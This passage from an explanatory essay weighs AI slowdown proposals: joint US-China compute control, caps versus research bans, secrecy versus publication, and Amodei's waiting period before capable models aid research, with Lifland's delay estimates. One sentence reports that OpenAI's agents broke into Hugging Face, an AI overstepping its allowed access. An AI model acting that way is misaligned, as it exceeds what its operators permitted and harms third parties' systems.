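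*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how the deal would work. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They would move these into data centres both sides could audit, then gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would pause, with AI about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

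Forethought reports that the plan would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. That is about 4.6x a year for nine years, close to the present rate, so the slowdown would have to come mainly from software. Governments would steer companies away from algorithms that are easy to copy and towards improvements that don't spread easily, such as huge collections of training tasks.

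The argument for restricting compute rather than research is that governments can monitor chips and switch them off, but can't take back an algorithm once people know it. Even so, Alexander doesn't expect the deal to hold forever, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous system on a university department's hardware. Stopping that entirely, he writes, "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions", so he wants the two countries to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two.

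A new paradigm could come sooner. By the Lindy rule that Alexander used in May, the chance of another advance as large as the Transformer by 2040 is 14 / (9 + 14), or 61%. The plan might still work if the new method needed enormous clusters, but it would be in serious trouble if the method worked on the 1.5% of chips that the inspectors had missed.

### If the gains depend on scale

Scher and colleagues want to cap compute and ban research, while the AI Futures Project wants to increase compute but slow research. Forethought argues that scale-dependent techniques make the ban less necessary and the slowdown harder to achieve.

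The usual estimate that training efficiency improves 3x a year comes from a period when training runs kept growing. If much of that progress came from techniques that became more valuable with scale, it would have been slower under a compute cap. In an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, efficiency doubled every 7 months at the compute of leading models but every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. At the slower rate, developers limited to 10^24 FLOP would need seven years to match what 10^26 FLOP achieves today, compared with four at the faster rate. The cap might stay effective for even longer, because nearly all of the progress at constant compute came from the Transformer, which everyone already uses.

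Now imagine an undiscovered method that is exactly as good as today's methods at 10^26 FLOP, and whose gain grows with compute as the Transformer's did, roughly as C^0.39. At the 10^32 FLOP that *AI 2040* would allow, its gain would be

(10^6)^0.39 ≈ 220

so even a clumsy version would be hard to miss. Under a cap of 10^24, it would be about six times less efficient than existing methods, and most researchers would drop it. A few might notice that its results improved unusually fast with size, but they couldn't legally build the model that would make it useful.

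Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. His catalogue of 36 innovations suggests that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even if nobody could use more compute than GPT-2 took or more than eight H100s. But a count of innovations gives a small change to the optimiser as much weight as the Chinchilla correction, and Gundlach attributes 88% of the gain to two changes. Researchers under a cap might therefore keep making most of their usual discoveries but gain much less from them.

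Forethought partly acknowledges the limits of its argument. The measurements cover only pretraining, and a compute cap would not stop people from improving data, which helps small models too. More importantly, the argument assumes that future techniques will resemble past ones. It addresses Scher's worry about steady progress well, but does little to address the worry about a different paradigm. If Forethought is right, the case for banning research depends mainly on how seriously one takes the possibility of a method like the one Byrnes describes.

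### Policing research on small models

Byrnes himself has no hope for such a ban. In *Foom & Doom 1* he calls regulating people who play with small models and post the results online "a hell of an ask". Scher and colleagues cite restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents, but that research needs materials and equipment that inspectors can look for, while someone testing a new learning rule may need only an ordinary computer.

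An imperfect ban could still reduce the danger. In the earlier example of 1,000 small groups, stopping half of them roughly halved the yearly chance of discovery, assuming the groups' chances were independent. But governments would have to stop many people who would never have found anything.

It would also be hard to decide which research to forbid. Vaswani and colleagues developed the transformer while trying to improve machine translation, which sounds like the kind of safe, specific application the MIRI draft would exempt. Training on human feedback came partly out of safety research, then made models far better at following instructions. A narrow ban would probably have missed both techniques. A ban broad enough to catch them would also have stopped work on translation and safety, and given officials a great deal of power over what scientists may study. Scher and colleagues hope the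 restrictions would do little damage outside AI, but concede that they may have to be "somewhat broad" within it.

### Secret methods and published ones

A milder option is to allow the research but keep the results secret. Companies already do this for commercial reasons, but it seems to delay competitors only for a limited time. DeepSeek matched o1 within months, even though OpenAI had kept o1's training method secret. The intrusions that Christiano described suggest that secrets can also leak.

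Secrecy has a downside for safety too. Anthropic and OpenAI both removed details from METR's reports on them. If the details OpenAI removed would have explained why its agents broke into Hugging Face, other companies lost a chance to avoid the same mistake.

The AI Futures Project would do the opposite and make all AI research public. Governments and outside scientists could then see what each company was doing and object to it. Companies would also have less reason to race for a new paradigm, because none could keep it to itself. But any secret project would learn of a breakthrough as soon as everyone else did. Sharing discoveries only between the US and Chinese governments would keep them from smaller groups, but if a method needed very little hardware, either government could run it without the other knowing.

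Whether to restrict publication of a technique should depend mostly on how much compute it needs. If it needs 100,000 chips, small groups gain little from reading about it, while outside researchers can look for its faults. If it runs on a gaming card, small groups can use it, and nobody can undo its publication. It is hard to tell which kind a technique is before it is published. A large gain on a small amount of hardware would be a reasonable warning sign, whatever the researchers were trying to do.

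### Dario Amodei's waiting period

The proposals from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are much milder. He first called for slower progress in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined proposed American legislation. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

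Most of his proposals concern particular models. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and outside experts would test it. The government could block a model that was too dangerous. These rules would apply whether the model had improved through scale or through a new technique. Companies would also have to give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which would let the evaluators see research in progress but not forbid it.

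Only the "speed limit" restricts research directly. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. The rule would limit how much research AI systems do, but people could still study and publish anything. It would not affect a small group working on a new paradigm with its own ideas.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimated that if this continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic has also postponed its next pretraining run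 by six weeks while other research continues, which Lifland estimated would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

In this model, a short limit on automated research gains more time than a longer delay in scaling. The comparison is uneven because the 14-day wait would apply to every new model, while the six-week delay happens once. AI speeding up research also plays a large role in the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of delaying pretraining.

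Lifland would prefer to cap the compute that companies use for AI research and development. This would cover much more compute than a limit on single training runs, since final runs accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that growth in compute drives better algorithms, the cap would slow new techniques as well as scaling, and officials would not have to judge which ideas are dangerous. Lifland still thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he would also seek an international deal.
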